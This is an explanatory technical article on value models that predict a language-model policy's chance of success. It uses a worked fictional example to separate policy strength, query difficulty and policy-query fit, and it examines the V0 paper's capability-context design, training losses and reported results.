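# Value models that rank policies: should their predictions reflect the policy's record or the difficulty of the query?

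## What does a value model predict?

A value model predicts how likely an AI system is to succeed at a task, before the system starts or while it is working. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

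In practice, such predictions are useful because they can save money and time. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success from a model's internal activity before it wrote anything. They used the predictions to choose which of several models should get each mathematics problem, and matched the performance of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's evaluation results during training instead of running the full evaluation each time, which cut each check from about an hour to about three minutes.

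### Policies, rollouts and success rates

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system that acts. Here, a policy is a language model, or one checkpoint of it (a copy saved partway through training), together with the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens. A query is a problem given to the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a query, with its score, and a trace is the reasoning text the policy writes during that attempt. Because the policy picks tokens partly at random, it can solve a query on one rollout and fail it on the next.

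The score is the reward, which throughout is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can check it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual checks, such as matching the final answer in mathematics or running tests on code. Another AI model's opinion doesn't count as verifiable in this strict sense.

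A policy's success rate on a query is the share of its attempts that are correct. For a policy π and a query q,

$$s(\pi, q) = \Pr(\text{an answer sampled from } \pi \text{ on } q \text{ is correct}).$$

Nobody can observe this number directly, so researchers estimate it by averaging the results of sampled rollouts. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per query for small models and only 5 for a larger one. With a true rate of 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06 at 50 rollouts and about 0.19 at 5. The "ground truth" that researchers use to grade a value model is therefore often fairly imprecise.

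The following success rates will serve as the running example. They are fictional, picked to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Algebra query | Geometry query | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Query's average | 0.65 | 0.35 | |

The averages in the right-hand column are the policy priors: 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A policy prior is what we can know about a policy before reading the current query. In practice it is an average over hundreds or thousands of queries, which the two here represent. The averages in the bottom row measure query difficulty, 0.65 for algebra and 0.35 for geometry. Despite the name, a higher number means an easier query.

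A is the stronger policy on average, and B is still the better choice for geometry.

Difficulty could also mean difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores based on human students' results. They trained simple predictors on the internal activity of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, to forecast its success. As they let the model reason for longer, the rank correlation between the forecast difficulty and the human scores fell from roughly 0.65 to 0.45. From here on, query difficulty refers to an average over policies.

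### Value before and during an attempt

The value of a state is the reward one can expect from that state onward, if a stated policy does the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,\text{reward} \mid \text{start from } s,\ \text{continue with } \pi\,].$$

For a language model, the state is the query plus whatever the policy has written so far. When the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end, the expected reward equals the probability of success. Before the policy has written anything, the value is its success rate on the query, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the value of the geometry query is 0.25 under A and 0.45 under B. The superscript π is necessary because the query has no definite value until a policy is specified.

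The definition also applies to an unfinished attempt. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a partial trace as the chance that a given language model, continuing from there, ends at a correct answer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) allows the partial trace to be empty, so a bare query and a half-written solution are scored on the same scale. In both cases, the value can be estimated by having the policy continue from the same text several times and taking the fraction of continuations that reach a correct answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five continuations are correct, so the estimate is 0.6.

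All this sampling takes a lot of compute, and a value model replaces it with a single prediction. In training, the value model is often called a critic, and its prediction can serve as a baseline, which is an expected reward to subtract from the actual one. Besta and colleagues point out that standard methods keep retraining the critic while the policy learns. A correct answer to the geometry query stays correct throughout training, but A's chance of finding it might rise from 0.25 to 0.70, and a critic that still outputs 0.25 is then wrong.

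### Reward models answer other questions

Value models are easily confused with reward models because both are learned models that output a score, often with the same architecture. An outcome reward model estimates whether a finished answer is correct, while a process reward model scores a trace step by step. Usually neither receives information about which policy wrote the text.

Suppose policy A starts the geometry query by writing down the right equation. A process reward model in the strict sense should give this step full marks, but the value may barely move from 0.25, because A usually gets the equation right and goes wrong later. A step can also be wrong while the value is high, if it contains a mistake that the policy nearly always notices and fixes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction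 between a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer later.

In practice, it is hard to separate models that predict value from models that judge correctness, mostly because of how people make the training data. Human labels for each step are expensive. A common substitute is to run several continuations from each step and label the step by how many succeed, which estimates value under the policy that wrote the continuations. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of label. A process reward model trained on 860,000 samples with continuation-based labels scored 40.1 on a test of locating the first error in a solution, while one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5. On choosing the best of eight finished answers, the continuation-based model scored slightly higher,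 65.9 to 64.9. The second gap is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if training on continuation-based labels led the model to predict something closer to value than to correctness.

Many outcome reward models output a probability at every token, so they also score partial answers, and these scores resemble values. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes the two by the source of their training targets. Outcome reward models are trained on fixed labels collected in advance, while value functions are trained on fresh attempts by the current policy.

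### Ranking and calibration

Predictions can be good in two ways. They can rank well, with higher predictions for cases that are more likely to succeed, or they can be calibrated, with probabilities that match how often success occurs. If a model is calibrated, about a quarter of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.25 succeed.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose policy A produces 100 rollouts on each query, with 95 successes on algebra and 25 on geometry. The total is 120 successes and 80 failures, which form 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. A value model that outputs the exact success rates, 0.95 and 0.25, ranks 7,125 pairs correctly, ties 2,350 and ranks 125 incorrectly, for an AUC of 0.86.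 No model that sees only the query can do better here, because the query doesn't show which attempts will fail.

For calibration, Park and colleagues use two common measures, both of which are better when lower. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins of similar size, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. Here is how three predictors do on A's 200 rollouts:

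| Predictor | Algebra | Geometry | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rates | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.12 |
| A's average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The inflated predictor ranks as well as the exact one, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but its probabilities are badly off. It gives 0.85 for a query that A solves a quarter of the time. A predictor that outputs A's average for every query has zero calibration error, since A succeeds on 60% of these rollouts, but it doesn't distinguish algebra from geometry at all. Park and colleagues warn about this loophole in measures that use bins. The Brier score penalizes the failure to distinguish them, but even a perfect model scores above zero unless every outcome is certain.

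Picking the best of several answers requires only the correct order, but deciding how many attempts to make requires an accurate success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of independent attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), rounded up. For A on geometry, that is 17. The inflated predictor's 0.85 would lead to 3 attempts, which give only a 58% chance of at least one success. A's average of 0.60 would lead to 6 attempts and an 82% chance, so a prediction that is calibrated over all of A's work can still mislead on a particular query.

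Park and colleagues used an off-the-shelf process reward model to set the number of attempts for six language models on a standard set of mathematics problems. Its scores were so optimistic that all six got about one attempt per problem, out of a possible 64. The weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 23% of the problems this way, compared with 48% when it used all 64 attempts. After the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for each language model, Llama-3.2-1B got about 41 attempts per problem on average and solved 46%. They remark that the optimism is perhaps unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model is answering, and the process reward model doesn't have that information as an input.

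Language models that forecast their own results show the same split. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUC above 0.5. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Some models' profits rose considerably with experience, mostly because they declined more tasks, while their AUC improved only slightly.

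### What should move the number?

Suppose a value model correctly predicts 0.25 for policy A on the geometry query. Which facts should that prediction be based on?

A's record alone gives 0.60, and the difficulty of the query alone gives 0.35. Both averages are above the correct value of 0.25, so the prediction must also reflect how A in particular performs on geometry. The output should also change with the inputs. It should rise to 0.45 if B replaces A, and to 0.95 if A gets the algebra query instead. A model could correctly output 0.25 for A on the geometry query and still get both of those changes wrong.

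It is not fully settled whether a policy's record belongs in the prediction at all. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a value model meant to work for any policy, calls the information in that record a "shortcut" in one passage and a valid part of the truth in another.

Once the attempt is under way, the trace adds information that none of the averages contain. Suppose A has written half a solution to the geometry query, and 60% of its continuations from that point succeed. What A has written so far has raised the value from 0.25 to 0.60. But 0.60 is also A's average, so a value model that used only A's record, and neither the query nor the trace, would output the same number.

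The value of a trace also depends on the policy that continues it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe a problem about complex numbers on which a small model and a larger one write essentially the same correct opening. The larger model then finds a geometric shortcut to the answer, while the small one fails to solve the problem with trigonometry. They put the value of the shared opening near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the small one. They report no count of continuations, so these values are imprecise, but a single case is enough to show that identical text can have different values under different policies.

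A longer trace doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models work through 500 software-repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

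## How does a prediction split into policy strength, query difficulty and fit?

Before an attempt starts, a prediction can draw only on the policy, the query and how well the two suit each other. The simplest way to separate these is to treat a success rate as a sum:

$$s(\pi, q) = m + a_\pi + b_q + f_{\pi,q}$$

Here m is the mean of all the success rates, a is the distance of the policy's average from m, and b is the distance of the query's average from m. Whatever remains is f, the policy-query fit. The running example splits like this:

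| | Grand mean | Policy | Query | Fit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on algebra | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 0.95 |
| A on geometry | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| B on algebra | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| B on geometry | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.45 |

Without the fit column, the sums for geometry would be 0.45 for policy A and 0.25 for policy B. A's greater overall strength gives it a 0.20 advantage on any query, but on geometry fit favors B by 0.40, so B ends up 0.20 ahead. A value model that had every average right but no information about fit would therefore always rank the two policies wrongly on geometry.

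Such reversals also occur between real models. In *V0*, Zhang and colleagues list the results of 11 open models on 12 benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has about 20 times as many parameters, have nearly the same average, 0.433 and 0.427. The small model leads on the Olympiad benchmark, 0.315 to 0.192, and the large one leads on Minerva Math, 0.514 to 0.283. Fit may have little to do with knowledge. The large model scored only 0.007 on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while its non-thinking sibling scored 0.343. A length limit may have cut off the large model's answers. The cause makes no difference to a value model, because the success rate is low either way.

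Measuring fit takes repeated attempts. If A tries a geometry query once and fails, the reason could be poor fit or bad luck. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the scores of AI systems by system, question, grader and their combinations. It uses three runs of each because a single run can't separate the effect of a particular combination from random noise.

With enough repeat runs, fit accounts for a large part of the variation in scores. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 language models 30 times on each of six tasks and divided the variation among its sources. The dominant sources were item difficulty and two forms of fit, one between models and benchmarks and the other between models and particular items. They did not list overall model strength as dominant. Differences between repeat runs accounted for 0.6% of the variation, and 26.7% remained unexplained.

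### Counting the parts in bits

Zhang and colleagues split information instead of success rates. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The formula in *V0* is

$$I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X \mid C)$$

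Y is the result of an attempt, 1 or 0, and X is the query. C is the capability context, a list of past queries with the policy's results that describes the policy. The left side is how much learning both the query and the context reduces uncertainty about the result. I(Y; C) is the reduction from the context alone. I(Y; X | C), where the bar means "given", is the further reduction from learning the query once the context is known.

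Zhang and colleagues call I(Y; C) the "context shortcut" and I(Y; X | C) "causal reasoning", or "instance reasoning" in their appendix. They also prove that, whenever policies differ in strength, a value model can lower its training error using the context alone.

The formula itself is the chain rule for mutual information, which holds for any three variables. It works equally well in the other order:

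$$I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; C \mid X)$$

The *V0* appendix also uses this order when discussing reward models. A reward model that receives only the query can capture at most I(Y; X) and misses I(Y; C | X).

The running example shows how much the order matters. The numbers below are calculated from the example's fictional success rates, not taken from *V0*. Suppose someone picks one of the two policies and one of the two queries independently, each with equal probability, and the context identifies the policy perfectly. The overall success rate is 0.50, so the uncertainty about the result starts at 1 bit.

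Learning only the policy moves the expected success rate to 0.60 or 0.40, which removes 0.029 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.971. Learning only the query moves the rate to 0.65 or 0.35, which removes 0.066 bits. Learning both gives the exact rate (0.95, 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45) and removes 0.244 bits on average. The other 0.756 bits come from chance in the individual attempt, and no prediction made beforehand can remove them.

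| | Credit to the policy | Credit to the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy counted first | 0.029 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
| Query counted first | 0.178 | 0.066 | 0.244 |

The policy and the query, each taken alone, provide a total of only 0.095 bits. A predictor needs both to get the remaining 0.149 bits. The chain rule assigns this joint part to whichever input comes second, which is why the policy's share is six times larger in the bottom row.

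So the term that Zhang and colleagues call "causal reasoning", at 0.215 bits, is made up of 0.149 bits of joint information and 0.066 bits of query difficulty. If we remove fit from the table, the success rates become 0.75 and 0.45 for A and 0.55 and 0.25 for B, so algebra is easier than geometry by the same amount for both. The "causal reasoning" term is still 0.069 bits, although a value model could capture all of it by knowing each policy's average and that geometry is harder. Elsewhere in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues associate the term with "specific problem difficulties".

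The formula doesn't establish causation either. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result carries as much information about the query as the query does about the result, even though the result doesn't cause the query. A causal claim needs an intervention, such as giving the same query to a different policy. By that standard, the policy is as much a cause of success as the query, since replacing A with B on algebra lowers the success rate from 0.95 to 0.35.

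Whether 0.029, 0.066 and 0.149 add up to the total also depends on drawing the policy and the query independently. If people tend to give hard queries to strong policies, knowing the policy gives some information about the query. The separate amounts for policy and query then overlap, and together they can exceed the total.

### Baselines plus an interaction

A different equation in the *V0* appendix comes closer to the additive split. Zhang and colleagues introduce it to interpret a test of whether a value model's errors correlate with policy strength or query difficulty. They suppose that a perfect value model V* has the form

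$$V^*(x, C) = \Phi(\mu(C), D_x) + \Delta(x, C)$$

Here μ(C) is the policy prior and D is the difficulty of query x. Φ combines these two averages into what the paper calls "statistical baselines", and Δ is the rest, the "reasoning interaction". Zhang and colleagues call policy strength and query difficulty "valid components of the ground truth" and reject the idea that a good value model should ignore either.

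Query difficulty is part of "causal reasoning" in the information formula, but in the baseline equation it is part of the baseline, along with the policy's record. The baseline equation is more useful for finding out what a value model relies on, because it separates difficulty from fit. If Φ just adds the effects, the baseline for A on geometry is 0.45 and Δ is −0.20.

The split also makes it easier to defend calling the policy's record a "shortcut". The record can be a valid part of a prediction but is incomplete on its own. A value model that outputs 0.60 for policy A on every query uses correct information about A's record but ignores query difficulty and fit.

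"Reasoning" in these labels means inference by the value model. The policy hasn't written anything yet, so it has no reasoning to assess. A nonzero Δ doesn't require sophisticated inference, since a value model could get A's −0.20 right just from the fact that A usually fails at geometry.

Zhang and colleagues don't specify Φ. Δ is whatever Φ leaves over, so its size is undefined until someone chooses how Φ combines strength and difficulty. Addition is one choice, and psychologists who study tests have long used another.

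### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests that describe each answer by properties of the person and of the question, or item, instead of using only total scores. In *On Specific Objectivity*, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, one of its founders, traces the idea to a 1951 investigation of 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties. Their schools had tested them over several years with increasingly hard texts, so the raw error counts were not comparable between tests.

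For questions with right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed that the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{\theta\sigma}{1 + \theta\sigma}$$

where θ belongs to the person and σ, the easiness, belongs to the item. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then simply θσ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With ability defined as log θ and difficulty as −log σ,

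$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the log-odds of success are 0, which is a probability of 0.50. Log-odds of 1 correspond to 0.73 and log-odds of 3 to 0.95.

This model has no term for fit, so the stronger of two test takers is stronger on every item by the same amount in log-odds. Rasch showed that this makes it possible to estimate the abilities without knowing the difficulties, and vice versa. The comparison between two test takers then doesn't depend on which items they answered.

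The running example lacks that property. A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.40 when algebra and geometry are equally common. With three geometry queries for every algebra query, both average 0.425, and with even more geometry B becomes the stronger policy on average. When there is fit, a policy prior depends on the mix of queries as well as the policy, so a value model that applies the prior to a different mix may start from the wrong estimate.

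How badly does a model without fit do on real language models? Often not badly. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) treats language models as test takers and gives each a single ability across all datasets. In tests on a hidden 20% of the answers, the Rasch model fitted well enough to support the conclusion that one ability explains each model's performance. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) shows what difficulty adds. In its experiment, one language model wrote out a structured expression and another had to recover it. A Rasch model with only the abilities of the 16 language models had a log loss of 0.44, and adding the difficulty of each expression lowered it to 0.38. (Log loss penalizes predictions more heavily the more confident they are in the wrong outcome, so lower is better.)

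### Fit depends on the scale

The Rasch model adds in log-odds, while the split at the start of this section adds in probabilities. The two can disagree about whether there is any fit at all. Take a stronger and a weaker policy, an easy and a hard query, and log-odds that follow the Rasch model exactly. The probabilities are in parentheses:

| | Easy query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger policy | 3 (0.95) | 1 (0.73) |
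| Weaker policy | 1 (0.73) | −1 (0.27) |
| Gap | 2 (0.22) | 2 (0.46) |

In log-odds, the gap between the policies is 2 on both queries, so fit is zero. In probabilities, the gap is 0.22 on the easy query and 0.46 on the hard one, and the additive split gives a fit of plus or minus 0.06. The stronger policy has little room to improve on the easy query, where its success rate is already close to 1, so this fit isn't evidence of a special talent for hard queries. Strength and difficulty alone would give it an impossible success rate of 1.01 on the easy query.

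The problem is familiar in psychology. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two influences have additive effects on memory strength but appear to interact when the outcome is the probability of recall. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that in medicine, the presence of an interaction can depend on whether researchers compare risks by subtraction or by division. It adds that an interaction need not have a meaningful causal interpretation, which is another reason for caution with the labels in *V0*.

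No rescaling that preserves order can remove a reversal, where the lines on a graph cross, because the order of the policies changes from one query to another. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some such rescaling can always remove an interaction in which the lines don't cross. A beats B on algebra and loses to B on geometry in probabilities, log-odds or any other units that keep larger values larger. In log-odds, the policy effect in the running example is 0.67 in either direction, the query effect is 0.91 and the fit is 1.12, so fit is still the largest part.

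A statement such as "fit explains half of the variation" therefore means little without the scale, but no scale is needed to say that the weaker policy wins on geometry.

### Fit among 1,348 language models

A common extension of the Rasch model gives each item its own discrimination, a factor that sets how sharply the item separates strong and weak test takers. This still can't produce a reversal, because the test taker with the higher ability keeps the higher predicted probability on every item, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

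They used a model that does allow reversals. It places every language model and every item as a point on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

In their notation, θ is the overall performance of language model m, already on the log-odds scale, and β is the easiness of item i. The last term is the distance between the model's position z and the item's position w. A language model does better than its overall performance suggests on items close to it and worse on items far away.

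Luo and colleagues applied this to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, a version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly. But on 2,158 items, only one of the two was right. This disagreement alone doesn't prove fit, since two equally able models would also disagree often if luck affected each answer. The results by task are harder to explain by luck. Phi scored 92% on adjective order and 22% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both.

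Predictions on hidden answers give a more direct test. For 100 of the language models, Luo and colleagues repeatedly hid 57,400 results and predicted them with and without the map. The map lowered the log loss from 0.3538 to 0.3320, and the improvement appeared in all ten repetitions. The gain is modest, but it measures only the fit missed by the version without the map, which, unlike a plain Rasch model, already allowed each language model to be better or worse at each combination of task and correct answer. The test covered language models and items that were already in the data, so it doesn't show that anyone could predict fit for a new query from its text, which a value model has to do.

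Some of the fit very likely arose because some models gave the same answer to every question in a task. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no questions, BgGPT got all 122 items right where the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. That they repeated one answer is an inference, because the data record only whether each answer was correct. Both models average near 50% on the task, and neither average helps much in predicting whether the model will get a particular item right.

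One might want to remove such habits before judging a model's strength. When Luo and colleagues left the estimated effect of the correct answer out of the scores, Phi fell from rank 396 to 814 and DeepSeek rose from 344 to 97. It isn't clear that the adjusted ranks are better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer labels such as A or B with a ranking based on the full text of the answers. Adjusting for label effects lowered the rank correlation with the full-text ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

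## How can a value model judge a policy it was not trained on?

A value model can judge an unfamiliar policy if its input includes a description of that policy. In V0 (Zhang et al., ICML 2026), this description is the policy's record on past queries, called the capability context.

An ordinary critic has no such input, so it needs retraining as the policy changes. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training method, this takes a lot of compute because the critic is often as large as the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a newer method, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each query and uses their average reward as the baseline. This requires many answers, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. With groups of 16, policy A from the running example would get the algebra query right all 16 times in 44%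 of groups.

V0 takes information about the policy as input instead of storing it in its weights. The value $V^{\pi}(x)$ of a query $x$ becomes $V(x, C_\pi)$, where $C_\pi$ is the policy's capability context. If policy A gets better at geometry, its recent results change, and V0's prediction can change with them while its weights stay the same. The zero in the name refers to the point before the policy has written anything, so V0 scores queries and not partial traces.

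### Turning a record into a table

To estimate how likely A is to solve the geometry query, V0 receives that query and 256 others that A has already attempted. These 256 are drawn at random from a larger pool, and each is labeled 1 if A solved it and 0 if it did not.

An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, first converts each of the 257 queries into a list of 1,024 numbers. Queries with similar meanings get similar lists. Training V0 does not change the embedding model's weights, and the embedding model's input does not include the results, so a query gets the same numbers whichever policy attempted it.

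The prediction comes from TabPFN, a neural network for tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) describes its training on around 100 million synthetic tables. Each table had some entries in one column hidden, and the network learned to predict them from the remaining data. Given a new table, TabPFN processes the complete and incomplete rows together and predicts the missing entries in a single pass, with no further training. This is called in-context learning.

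The result approximates a Bayesian prediction, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$P(r \mid x, C_\pi) = \int P(r \mid x, M)\, P(M \mid C_\pi)\, dM$$

Here r is the result and M is a hypothesis about what policy A can do. One hypothesis might be that A is good at algebra and bad at geometry, another that A is mediocre at everything. A's record makes some hypotheses more probable, and the prediction averages over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. TabPFN's starting assumptions about which hypotheses are likely come from its synthetic tables, which have nothing to do with language models.

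V0 uses version 2.5 of TabPFN. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), this version suits tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, far more rows than V0 needs. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a successor with about 20 times as many parameters.

Embeddings don't fit well into such a table because TabPFN relies on each column having a fixed meaning, such as age or income. An embedding spreads its information across all 1,024 numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. V0 therefore puts an adapter between the embedding model and TabPFN. The adapter contains 168 learned probes, each of which extracts six numbers from an embedding, for a total of 1,008 columns. (Six is divisible by three, and TabPFN-2.5 processes columns in groups of three.) Another component adjusts the probes slightly for each query. Zhang and colleagues suggest "arithmetic complexity" as an example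 of what a probe might capture.

A's record is now a table with 256 rows, 1,008 feature columns and a column of results. The geometry query is row 257, with the result left blank, and TabPFN should fill in something close to 0.25. To evaluate B on the same query, one replaces the first 256 rows with B's record and keeps row 257. In the main experiments, training changes only the adapter. A batch of eight predictions takes about 600 milliseconds.

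The column of results is enough to estimate A's average, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 256 results. A more specific prediction also needs the feature columns. If A's failures are concentrated in rows that resemble the geometry query, the prediction for that query should drop below 0.60. The record doesn't show whether A fails at geometry because geometry is hard for every policy or because A is unusually bad at it, but predicting A's success doesn't require knowing the cause.

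### The shortcut argument

Zhang and colleagues worried that V0 would learn to output the average and little else, because the average is so easy to extract. Their argument starts with a theorem about cross-entropy, the usual training loss for predicted probabilities (called log loss in the previous section).

Suppose that half of all results in the training data are successes. A model that always predicts 0.50 has a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit. If the model instead predicts each policy's average, the loss drops to 0.47 bits for two equally common policies that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. For A and B, with averages of 0.60 and 0.40, it drops only to 0.97 bits. By the theorem, predicting each policy's average lowers the loss whenever the policies differ in strength, even if the model ignores the query.

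The proof depends on the shape of the entropy curve. The uncertainty about a result with success probability p is

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This curve peaks at p = 0.5 and bends downward everywhere. For any curve that bends this way, the average of the heights at several different points is lower than the height at the average point, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If μ(C) is the policy's average success rate, then

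$$\mathbb{E}[H_b(\mu(C))] < H_b(\mathbb{E}[\mu(C)]) = H_b(0.5) = 1$$

The left side is the loss of a model that predicts each policy's average, and the right side is the loss of a model that always predicts 0.50.

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that a partial answer is better than none. A model that has learned only the averages can still improve a great deal, because cross-entropy is lowest when a model predicts the exact success rates, which would reduce the loss to 0.76 bits in the running example. The same proof works for queries, since predicting each query's average also lowers the loss (to 0.93 bits in the example), and nobody takes that as a reason to expect V0 to ignore the policy.

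Zhang and colleagues argue that a value model that can lower its loss by learning the policy average will get stuck there, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, "will prioritize" this simpler pattern. They don't prove this, but it is plausible, since the average is available from one column and everything else requires working out how 1,008 other columns relate to success. The model might still learn the rest after it learns the average, and only experiments can show whether it does.

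### A loss that ignores policy strength

Their remedy is a second loss, computed on pairs of queries from one policy. Each pair has a query that the policy solves, x⁺, and one that it fails, x⁻. V0 produces a score s for each, in log-odds, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x^+, C) - s(x^-, C)\big)$$

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The loss is small when the solved query scores far above the failed one.

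Suppose a pair consists of the algebra query, which A solves, and the geometry query, which A fails. If a model predicts A's exact success rates, 0.95 and 0.25, its scores are 2.94 and −1.10. The difference is 4.04, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 0.02. Adding 1 to both scores raises the predictions to 0.98 and 0.48, which are too high, but the difference and the loss stay the same. Any shift that applies equally to all of a policy's scores cancels in the subtraction, so it affects neither the loss nor the gradient. A model that outputs A's average for both queries has a difference of 0 and a loss of 0.69, the same as if it output any other constant. Knowing A's overall strength therefore doesn't help a model reduce this loss.

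The cancellation has a price. Since each policy's scores can shift freely, nothing keeps the scores of A and B on a common scale. A model could score every query higher for B than for A without any increase in the ranking loss. Its outputs wouldn't be usable as probabilities either. Zhang and colleagues therefore put cross-entropy back:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + 0.75\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

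The loss that supposedly leads to the shortcut has three times the weight of the remedy. (The weights are only a rough guide to influence, because the two gradients can differ in size.)

The ranking loss also doesn't distinguish query difficulty from policy-query fit. A model that always treats geometry as harder than algebra would rank A's pair correctly without using A's record. It would rank incorrectly only for a policy like B, which is better at geometry.

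### How well V0 predicts

To produce training data, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train three language models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems called DAPO-Math-17k. They saved a checkpoint every 1,024 samples, which gave about 247 checkpoints per model, and treated each checkpoint as a separate policy. They sampled ten answers to each query from each checkpoint, then labeled the query positive or negative by comparing the observed success rate with 0.5.

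A label based on ten answers is fairly noisy near the threshold. B solves the geometry query 45% of the time, so it should count as a negative, but it would get more than half of ten attempts right in 26% of cases. Even a value model that predicted every success rate exactly would have an AUC below 1.

The main measure is within-policy AUC, which compares only queries put to the same checkpoint. The baseline is a standard value model, a critic with the same architecture as the policy. The critic first trains on the starting model's rollouts and then continues training at every step.

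| Policy | V0, first epoch | Standard, first epoch | V0, new queries | Standard, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.527 |

The first two columns cover the policy's first pass through its training problems. In that test, a value model's training data could include the same queries with results from other checkpoints. Remembering queries helps a lot there, because when one checkpoint fails a query, the next usually does too. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues kept a set of test queries out of training at every checkpoint. V0's score dropped by almost 0.2, which suggests that a good part of its earlier score came from familiarity with particular queries. The standard value model's score fell nearly to the level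 of guessing.

An AUC of 0.70 means V0 ranks about three in ten pairs wrongly. This is a useful but fairly weak signal for a query nobody has tried.

V0's lead is also largest early on. Over all epochs on the 4B policy, V0 scored 0.904 and the standard value model 0.898, with the same mean squared error. A much simpler method also did fairly well. It stores the last 2,048 results and averages those of the 64 queries most similar to the new one. On the three policies, it scored between 0.65 and 0.69 in the first epoch and between 0.75 and 0.86 over all epochs.

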